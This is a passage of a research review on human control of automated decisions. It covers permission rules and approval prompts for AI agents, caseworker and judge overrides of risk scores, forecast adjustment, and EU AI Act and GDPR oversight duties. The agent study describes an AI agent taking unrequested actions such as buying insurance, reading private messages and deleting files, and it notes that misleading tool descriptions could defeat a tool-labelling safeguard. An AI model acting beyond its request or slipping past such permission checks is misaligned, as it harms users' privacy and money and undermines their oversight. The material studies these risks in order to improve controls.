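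The rules failed mainly because most of them put off the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Nearly half of the participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Many programmers in the previous section had the opposite problem, with "allow" rules that permitted too much. Here, "allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 excess actions that ran. Participants approved the other 133 themselves when the agent asked, which was 66.8% of the excess actions their "ask" rules sent to them.

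The rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but the saving in total time was small enough to be due to chance. Judging by Yan's figures, writing the rules took about 31 seconds and answering the prompts about 98. If a second day were the same and the rules stayed in place, users would save about 44 seconds compared with approving every action. With longer use, the rules might therefore save enough time to be worthwhile, even if they did not improve protection.

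Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups, even though those who wrote rules let through more excess actions.

### Why the rule-writers approved more

The three groups did not all see the same prompts. Someone who chose "never" for private information did not get a prompt about reading her messages, so the most cautious people were not counted in the approval rate for that action. This could make the remaining rule-writers look more permissive than they were.

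It cannot explain the whole difference. The last column of the table shows the result if every rule-writer who did not get a prompt would have refused, which is the least favourable assumption for the claim that rule-writers approved more.

| Excess action | Approved: every action | Approved: automated review | Approved: own rules | Own rules, if all others had refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% | 89% |
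| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% | 54% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% | 49% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% | 43% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% | 49% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% | 54% |

Even on this assumption, the rule-writers approved each action more often than either of the other groups did, though some of the differences were tiny.

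Approval fatigue doesn't explain this well either. People who were asked to approve each action saw the most prompts and refused the most excess actions. Those with automated review saw nearly as many prompts as the rule-writers but approved fewer excess actions.

Writing rules may instead have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, so that they saw a prompt as the result of their own rule rather than a sign that something was wrong. Participants with automated review had learned that the agent would ask when it was unsure, which may have made them more suspicious. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 9 for the rule-writers. This explanation fits the difference in time, but a larger share of the automated-review group's prompts were about excess actions, which may take longer to judge. It also does not explain why people who approved everything,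 and got no such hint, were the most cautious. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan at first assigned people at random, but later recruited only for the rule-writing group because it was too small. The result holds without those later recruits, since among the 94 people from the first stage, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 percentage points less than those who approved everything. But only 16 of the 94 were rule-writers. If everyone had an equal chance of each design, a group that small would occur less than once in a thousand times. People may have quit the version with the extra step more often, and those who stayed may have been more easygoing. The gap is probably too consistent to dismiss, but a larger trial that counts everyone who starts would be a much better test.

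It is also debatable how many of the approvals were mistakes. Yan classed any action the user had not requested as excess, but a traveller may welcome a call to confirm her flight, and most participants in every group approved the call. Other approvals are harder to defend. Rule-writers received prompts about 56 excess actions of a kind they had said, before the simulated day, that the agent should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or cared less because the messages and money were not real.

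### When the software puts a tool in the wrong category

In the experiment, Yan assigned every action to a category by hand. A real product would have to do this automatically for thousands of tools, the functions an agent calls to send an email or make a payment. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. A language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labels what the tool can do. The program stores the labels and applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies.

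Yan tested the labels on 120 tools that three people had labelled independently. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the model matched every action label for 69% and got the main action right for 90%. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Asking the user about tools with uncertain labels reduced misses from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

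The 14% is a share of tools, not actions. Because the program stores its labels, one mistake can defeat a rule repeatedly. If it labels a tool that deletes files as one that only edits them, a user's "never delete" rule will never stop that tool. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use. It could be much higher if someone writes a misleading description on purpose, which the test did not cover.

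Asking about uncertain cases helped so little because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level that triggered a question. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs.

Some errors occur because Yan's program labels the tool instead of the action. A tool that runs any command can list files or erase them, but it gets the same labels either way. The program would have to inspect each request to tell these actions apart. For the bank rule, it would have to check what an email contains as well as whether the agent is sending one. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

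### Rules that could settle more

A better rule would decide more cases in advance without blocking what the user wants. Yan's four categories made such a rule almost impossible to write. Choosing "never" for all four would have blocked all seven excess actions, but also six of the 11 actions she had requested, including the ride to the airport. "Ask" was a reasonable choice for spending, sending and deleting.

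Narrower categories would help some people more than others. Before writing each rule, participants had considered two examples from that category. For 53 of the 114 "ask" rules, they had given different answers to the two examples, so a broad rule could not have matched both answers. Another 51 came from people who had wanted the agent to ask in both cases and might choose "ask" however precise the rules were. The other ten came from people who had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, then chose "ask" for the rule.

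A default of "never" might help with private information. It would not have blocked any requested action, because none of them needed that information, yet only ten of the 35 rule-writers chose it. If all of them had, and their other decisions had stayed the same, the group would have blocked 133 of the 245 excess actions (54%) instead of 97. That is about the same share as with automated review. This estimate depends on people keeping the default, but Yan's participants started with nothing selected. Users would also need an easy way to make an exception for a single task, such as getting help with a bank statement.

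Limits on amounts are easy to understand and enforce, and they cap the loss from any one mistake, but they are a poor way to distinguish what the user asked for from what they didn't. In Yan's simulated day, a limit of $30 per purchase would have blocked the $35 ride and allowed both the insurance and the lounge pass. A total budget of $40 would have worked for participants who saw the ride first, since it would have left too little for either extra. But for those who saw the insurance first, the agent would have spent $12 on it and then been unable to pay for the ride.

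A total budget still prevents many small payments from adding up to a large one, which a limit on each purchase cannot do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found that limits on combined actions were one of the two main gaps in existing systems.

An agent could also learn narrower rules from the user's decisions. Yan suggests that if someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the agent could offer to allow them in future and keep asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, which matters because some of her approvals may have been careless. Yan also describes Janus, a research system that turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one. Repeated approvals of messages to one recipient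 are stronger evidence of what a user wants than a single click, but nobody in Yan's study used such a feature.

For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This could work for moving an advertisement to the trash, if the cancel button is an enforced control and not a message to the model. It would work badly for reading private messages, because the agent cannot unread them.

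Rules tied to one task come closest to separating the requested actions from the rest. A request for a ride to the airport could let the agent pay one ride company once, up to $40, and buy nothing else. That would allow the ride and block the insurance and the lounge pass, whatever order the agent tried to buy them in. Yan cites two research systems that take related approaches. Conleash reuses an approval only for the same tool within set limits on its inputs, and MiniScope looks for the smallest sufficient set of permissions. Both express permissions in technical terms that ordinary users would struggle to check.

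The automated reviewer in Yan's experiment offers some evidence that software could draw this line from the user's request. Given the task, it asked participants about all seven excess actions, and about three that the task required (the ride and two deletions). If it had refused the excess actions instead of asking, none of them would have run. But the experiment covered only 18 scripted actions with clear instructions, and the reviewer judged each one once. A request to "sort out my trip" could cover the insurance as well as the ride, and the software would have to ask what the user meant or guess.

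## Overriding risk scores and adjusting forecasts

Some decision-support systems produce risk scores, which may estimate the chance that a child will enter foster care or that a defendant will commit a crime before trial. The official who sees the score can usually override it, but she cannot check it as a doctor checks a draft note, because the event has not happened yet. She may follow a bad prediction because of automation bias, or reject a good one because of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake.

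### How the Allegheny score works

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool produces a score that helps child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse, so the score doesn't affect whether those are investigated.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which contained two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed only the highest score for any child in the report.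 A caseworker gathered the facts and made a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor then made the final decision.

If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory." The caseworker could not override this, but the supervisor could if she documented her reasons.

The current version predicts only removal from the home. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), investigation is the default when the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under. When the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the tool recommends against investigating, but staff can investigate anyway without approval. In both cases the screen hides the score. The rules make it harder to overlook a child in danger than to investigate a family needlessly,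 which is a choice about values as well as prediction.

Supervisors overrode the default far less often than doctors override drug alerts. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors declined to investigate 21% of the children whose scores made investigation mandatory. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found 34%. The two studies covered different periods, and Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores instead of those shown on the screen.

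### What staff did when the score was wrong

The scores needed correcting because, for more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zero for parts of a family's history, so the tool calculated scores from incomplete records. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

Staff took the tool into account when choosing which reports to investigate. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they began using it, but among reports whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

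Staff did not follow the scores blindly either. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose scores were too low because of the fault, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have triggered the default about as often when the fault hid the default as when it did not, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

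Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that it marked by mistake. Below the highest band, they treated overestimated scores much like correct ones. Staff may have been cautious because a needless visit seems less harmful than leaving a child in danger.

The corrected score is itself only a prediction, so staff decisions that matched it were not necessarily right. Later events provide some evidence that they were. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those scored too low and in 15% of the rest. Investigators do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

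The fault was also unusually easy to notice because staff could still find the missing history in the county's records, which they had learned to read before the tool existed. Staff hired later might rely more on the score. If a model had the right records but gave them the wrong weight, staff would not find any history missing.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool displayed no explanation or list of inputs. Such a list might have helped staff notice the false zeros, but it might also have led them to think they no longer needed to open the original records.

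### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Critics worried that the county might one day let the tool decide alone, although county leaders said they had never done so. Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no others, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points with staff making the decisions.

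The county then supplied better data, and the researchers repeated their analysis. The table gives the new figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
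| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The hypothetical rule would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%, so the two policies differ in how many children are investigated as well as in who decides. But the relative gap was also smaller when staff used the tool, with Black children 16% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 36% under the tool alone.

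To find out why, the researchers observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. Staff said the tool did not properly account for the allegation itself. In one case, a judge had asked the agency to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The score was 20, but the caseworker saw no use in investigating. In another, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, and the caseworker overrode it because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

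Staff also thought the tool scored families too high if they had used many public services, because those families had more records. Correcting for this would affect Black families more often. Some caseworkers deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported, but one supervisor said the smaller racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome." The interviews took place in 2021, after the county had changed the tool, so they are weaker evidence about decisions made between 2016 and 2018.

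Rittenhouse and colleagues instead examined whether introducing the tool changed the racial gap in investigations that staff had produced without it. They compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after August 2016. The gap had been 10.9 points, and it fell by 3.3. In the highest score band, where investigation is usually the default, it fell by 6.0 points, or about 65%. Two of the three researchers helped write the 2017 report on the tool's development, so an independent replication would be useful.

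These results are compatible because staff and the tool can each narrow the gap that the other would create alone. In the corrected county data, the tool narrowed the staff's gap by less, from 7.8 points to 7.1, but those data start in 2015 and count children, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues start in 2010 and count reports. The overall gap also widened again in later years, though the improvement in the highest band lasted.

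Neither result means that discretion always helps or harms equality. The default probably helped because it made staff treat high-scoring families more alike. A racial gap can also close because officials investigate more white families rather than fewer Black families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of high-scoring cases rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children.

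In Kentucky's bail courts, overrides had the opposite effect. Research by the economist Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges there overrode recommendations more often for Black defendants than for others rated low-risk or moderate-risk. Judges in counties with a larger share of white residents also followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention.

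### Outcomes that nobody sees

To evaluate an override, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it, which court records rarely show. If a judge detains a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes the data contain.

Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 people, and a judge overrides it and releases 40 of them. Four of the 40 commit a crime, a rate of 10%. If the 60 people she detained would also have offended at a rate of 10%, she chose whom to release no better than chance, but if half of them would have offended, she chose much better than chance. The court's records would be the same in both cases because they can't include what the detained people would have done if released.

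The child-welfare studies have a version of this problem. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. When following the tool would have led to an investigation but staff did not open one, the researchers had to judge the tool by what happened without one. A child is less likely to enter foster care if no investigator visits, so the tool can look wrong because staff did not follow it.

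The measure was also fragile because correcting the data reversed the result. In the original data, the tool alone was accurate for 51.0% of children and staff with the tool for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. The researchers withdrew their claim that the tool alone was more accurate and now say the data do not support a clear conclusion either way.

De-Arteaga and colleagues largely avoided the problem by comparing decisions with the corrected score rather than with later outcomes. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted children who entered foster care within six months after staff decided not to investigate. Such cases fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% of those involving white children. This measure includes only danger that came to the county's attention again, and other changes over the same years could have affected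 the rates.

Evidence is better when access to a score is randomised and the outcome can be observed without an investigation. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that randomised whether workers could see a risk score. It found smaller racial disparities in investigations among low-scoring children. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version, report that access to the score also reduced hospital stays for child injuries. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not the agency has visited the family. The score came without a default, so workers could use it however they liked. But only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black, so the racial results may not apply to a place like Allegheny County.

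### Judges who override bail recommendations

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the quality of individual judges' overrides in a large US city. They developed a quasi-experimental method, which uses comparisons in ordinary records that resemble an experiment. When chance largely decides which judge hears a case, judges face similar groups of defendants. A lenient judge then releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and the behaviour of those people helps to fill in the missing outcomes.

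90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The researchers offer suggestive evidence that these better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

The finding weakens the case for trusting judges' overrides as a general policy, but it does not justify abolishing them. If a court could identify the better judges, it could study what they look for and perhaps teach it to others. Allowing only those judges to override would be harder to defend, because a court needs many cases to distinguish skill from luck, and because a defendant's options would depend on which judge heard the case.

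More scrutiny of judges does not seem to improve outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual pattern, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

A recommendation can also influence a judge without telling her anything new about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the decision's consequences for the judge. If a defendant offends after release, the judge may expect more blame if she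 released him against the algorithm's advice than if she followed it.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports the first real-world randomised trial of giving risk scores to a judge. In randomly selected cases, the judge received scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on them. She decided the other cases without either.

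*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) uses this design to avoid much of the selective-labels problem. For example, a judge might see 1,000 people with the recommendation and 1,000 without it, and release 700 from each group. Suppose 140 of those released without the recommendation commit a crime, compared with 120 of those released with it. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would offend if released. We can therefore infer, without knowing which detained people would have offended, that the recommendation led the judge to detain about 20 more people who would have offended and about 20 fewer who would not have.

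The algorithm alone is harder to assess because it would release some people whom the judge detained, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The data can then put upper and lower bounds on the algorithm's accuracy but may not give a single figure.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. This does not necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues' findings, because the two studies used different algorithms, courts and measures. A trial in one court also cannot show whether its judge resembles the majority in Angelova and colleagues' study or the better 10%. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.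 If so, courts have gained less from these tools than the tools' predictive accuracy suggested, regardless of how good the overrides were.

### Forecasts that people can adjust

Laboratory researchers can ask people to predict things that have already happened, so that every forecast can be checked against a known outcome. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own predictions and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The effect persisted even when they could make only very small changes, which suggests that they wanted some control over the result but cared little about how much.

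Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested the finding on a new task. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, using the weather, the time and the type of day. Everyone learned that a model's predictions were off by about 80 bikes on average. In two of the groups, participants decided once, before making 20 predictions, whether to use the model. Those who declined never saw its output.

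| What people could change | Chose the model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | 128.3 bikes |
| Each prediction by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% | 109.5 bikes |
| Each prediction by any amount | Everyone saw its predictions | 100.0 bikes |

The difference in errors between the second and third groups could be due to chance. Both groups did better than the first, but worse than the model would have done alone. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used each factor, but the charts had no significant effect on their choice or accuracy.

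These figures can be used to estimate why adjustment helped. If the model's error on these predictions was about 80 bikes, the people who rejected it in the first group had an average error of about 179. If those who rejected it in the second group did equally badly, the people who accepted it there had an average error of about 85, so their adjustments made the model's predictions worse by about 5 bikes.

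Let u0 be the share of people who use a fixed prediction and u1 the share who use an adjustable one. Let g be the amount by which the model beats people's own forecasts, and a the error that their adjustments add. Allowing adjustments reduces the average error when

(u1 − u0) × g > u1 × a.

Here the left-hand side is about 23 bikes and the right-hand side about 4. Allowing adjustments improved the decisions because more people then chose to use the model, even though the adjustments slightly reduced accuracy on average. If an employer could require everyone to use the model unchanged, accuracy on this task would be better still.

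Although the average doesn't show it, 67 of the 165 people who saw the model's predictions and could change them did better than the model. Some were probably lucky, since each made only 20 predictions, but others may have corrected real weaknesses in the model. Everyone in a group had the same limit on adjustments, so it restricted people who corrected real weaknesses as much as those who didn't.

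Sele and Chugunova (2024) found in *Putting a human in the loop* that adjustment could also reduce accuracy. Their 292 participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to monitor and adjust its recommendations raised this by 7 percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the final decisions were worse.

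The two results fit the same formula. In the bicycle study, people who rejected the model replaced it with much worse forecasts, so persuading them to use it was valuable. In Sele and Chugunova's study, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, which makes g zero, so greater uptake could not compensate for bad adjustments. Sele and Chugunova say the balance depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the person is, and whether she can understand the information behind its recommendation.

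Training may not correct algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public and people at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft with AI advice. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 45.1% and 44.4%. Both made this mistake more often than they accepted wrong advice. Most earlier cases in this report concern people who accept too much advice, but a control designed only to slow acceptance could worsen performance on a task like this.

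### Control over the process

People have outcome control when they can adjust a prediction after the model has produced it. With process control, they can influence how the model makes its predictions, for example by choosing which information or statistical method it uses. Process control is a kind of scope control, and it applies to every later case.

Cheng and Chouldechova compared process control with outcome control in a 2023 paper that Bohlen and colleagues cite. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced their aversion to the model, but letting them choose the inputs did not. Combining process and outcome control worked no better than either alone. An organisation that wants staff to accept a model may therefore be able to let them choose the training algorithm instead of letting them change each result.

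In business forecasting, too, people who can choose and configure a model are more satisfied and adjust its forecasts less afterwards, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). They are often good at avoiding the worst models, though they do not always pick the best. An organisation could therefore let users choose, but only from methods it has already tested.

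Process control adds less noise than adjusting every case, because a single choice of method treats similar cases alike. But it cannot respond to an unusual case. In Allegheny County, no choice of method would have let the tool account for the fact that the child in the report was already in custody. A poor choice also affects everyone, so who makes it matters more.

### When an override adds information

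An override is most likely to help when the official has relevant information that the model lacks, such as the allegation in a telephone call or a missing family history. If she only gives different weights to facts the model has already used, she is redoing the task it does best, and her overrides may depend on her mood or on a frightening case she remembers.

A simple condition shows how selective she has to be. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong. She overrides a share h of the wrong ones, gaining G each time, and a share f of the right ones, losing K each time. Her overrides help on average when

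w × h × G > (1 − w) × f × K.

If she overrides at random, h equals f, and her overrides can help only if the recommendations do more harm than good. In that case, the agency should withdraw the recommendations rather than rely on random overrides.

The fault in Allegheny County allows a rough estimate of how often flags must be wrong for overrides to help. Staff overrode 43% of the mandatory flags that appeared by mistake. They overrode about 29% of the correct ones, assuming they investigated those reports at the same rate as all reports that should have had a flag. If wrongly dismissing a report is as bad as wrongly investigating one, overrides at these rates help only when more than 40% of flags are wrong. The threshold is higher if wrongly dismissing a report is worse.

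This probably understates the staff's contribution. A flag counts as correct here if it matches what the tool should have displayed, and staff may have had good reasons to override some correct flags too. But it shows why people can catch more errors than they would by chance and still make the decisions worse overall.

People also need to find out when they were wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before the tool was introduced, hotline staff did not learn what happened to the families they had investigated or screened out, so they had little opportunity to improve. An agency could send staff those outcomes and ask them to record the fact behind each override. Reviewers could then check whether overrides based on facts outside the model turned out better than other overrides. In a bail court, this would work best for decisions to release someone against the algorithm's advice,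 because detaining someone against its advice leaves no outcome to check.

### Override rights that do not rest on accuracy

Even if an algorithm predicted better than every judge and caseworker, there would still be reasons to let them override it. The tool predicted events over the following two years, but Cheng and colleagues found that hotline staff also considered whether the child was safe now and whether an investigation would help. An accurate forecast of foster care doesn't settle whether the county should send someone to a family's home. A public official has the authority to make that decision, which requires weighing the danger to the child against the intrusion on the family.

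Responsibility is another reason to let judges override risk scores. The report on the first randomised trial lists human agency and accountability among the reasons people still make such decisions. A judge can hear a defendant's explanation and give reasons that a higher court can review. It is unfair to hold her responsible for the result if she cannot depart from the score. Albright's findings suggest that responsibility can weaken even when she can, since following the recommendation may protect her from blame.

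This argument supports giving officials real power to override, with enough time and information to use it. But that power gives no control to the parent or defendant whose life the score affects. A right to ask for human intervention would give them control, and it raises separate legal questions.

Discretion to override risk scores can make decisions less fair as well as less accurate. If most overrides are no better than random, two people with the same history may be treated differently because they had different judges, and one of them may go to jail. Requiring a written reason and a second opinion, as Allegheny County does for its highest scores, still allows exceptions but makes arbitrary ones harder. The county requires this only when staff decline to investigate, but a family that faces a needless investigation also deserves a reason.

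## What the law requires of overrides and settings

Laws on automated decisions differ in who gets which controls. The EU's AI Act gives powers to the people who supervise a system, while EU data-protection law gives rights to the person affected by a decision. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether clinicians can check a recommendation for themselves, and a certification rule for health records covers who can switch warnings on and adjust them. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that the person in control must catch.

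### What the AI Act gives the overseer

Many of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Breast-screening software will therefore usually count as high-risk, while an ordinary coding agent will not.

*Article 14*, the European Commission's official text of the rule on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider, the company that develops the system, must ensure this by building controls into it, specifying controls for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to apply, or both.

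The article lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to breast screening. The Act does not prescribe the tests in the last column, which are suggestions.

| The overseer must be able to | In breast screening | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | She knows that upgrading a mammography machine can shift the scores | Show her a month of shifted scores and see whether she notices |
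| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that a "normal" tag may make her read too quickly | In a set of old images, tag some cancers as normal and count how many she misses |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 0.3 may not mean a 30% chance of cancer | Ask her how many of 1,000 women with that score have cancer |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She rejects an alert or reads without the AI | Compare her overrides with later diagnoses |
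| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She switches it off, and two radiologists read every examination again | Run a drill and check that no examination goes unread |

The duty on automation bias is weak because a radiologist can know about the bias and still give in to it. A provider might try to meet this duty with a warning in the manual.

The power to override is stronger because it applies "in any particular situation", so letting a hospital abandon the software altogether is not enough. But the power belongs to whoever the deployer puts in charge of oversight, who may not be the person using the system. A rule like Allegheny County's, under which a supervisor can override a mandatory flag but a caseworker cannot, would probably comply if the supervisor were the assigned overseer.

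Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms two-thirds of false matches, the same rate at which doctors missed faulty AI drafts, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 44% of false matches. The figure would be higher if both people mistake a close resemblance for a match, or if the second person sees the first one's answer. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match can do great harm.

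The word "effectively" suggests that a control must work in practice. The Act also requires the provider to assess what oversight the system needs and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. But it doesn't require the provider to state how accurate the system and its overseer are together. A regulator could argue that an overseer who misses most errors is not effective, but could not cite a threshold in the Act.

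### What the organisation using the system must add

A provider can supply an override button but cannot ensure that a hospital gives staff time to use it, so Article 26 of the EU AI Act also places duties on the deployer. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight* lists among these duties giving overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months.

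"Support" ought to include enough time, but the article sets no limit on workload. An official who has to check 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. Even if she is well trained and free to override the system in every case, she may not have time to open the records that would show her where it is wrong.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, distinguishes between recording that oversight took place and showing what it consisted of. In its example, a clinician overrides a confident recommendation, and the test is whether the hospital could show six months later what she saw and which version of the model she used. This standard is useful for investigating a single case, but even a complete record of every decision would not show how many errors the clinicians missed unless someone also checked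 the recommendations they accepted.

### Later dates and unfinished guidance

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the AI Omnibus, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

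The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, can presume that its system meets the matching requirement of the Act. A standard could therefore define "effectively overseen" by a specific test, such as planting errors and counting how many the overseer catches. It could also require only a written procedure, which would let a provider comply without measuring anything.

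The Commission has drafted guidelines on transparency and on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Future of Privacy Forum lists guidelines still to come on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3). These articles mainly concern how the Act fits with other EU law, so the guidelines may include little on how to prove that an override works. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already issued its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

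### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

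The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. If a bank employee approves every refusal, the bank can argue that a human made the decision and that Article 22 does not apply. To prevent this, European data-protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decisions that the employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture and that she must have the authority and competence to change the result. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, recommends the GDPR as a guide for organisations planning oversight under the AI Act.

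The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the lending decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

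The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bank could not explain the woman's score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA could have explained it, but without this ruling it would have had no duty to do so under Article 22.

This test depends on how people behave as well as what powers they have. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 low scores and its staff, who are free to ignore them, lend to ten of the applicants. The bank could hardly deny that it relies heavily on the score. If they lent to 300, it would have a better argument that it does not. The Court set no percentage, so cases in between are open to dispute.

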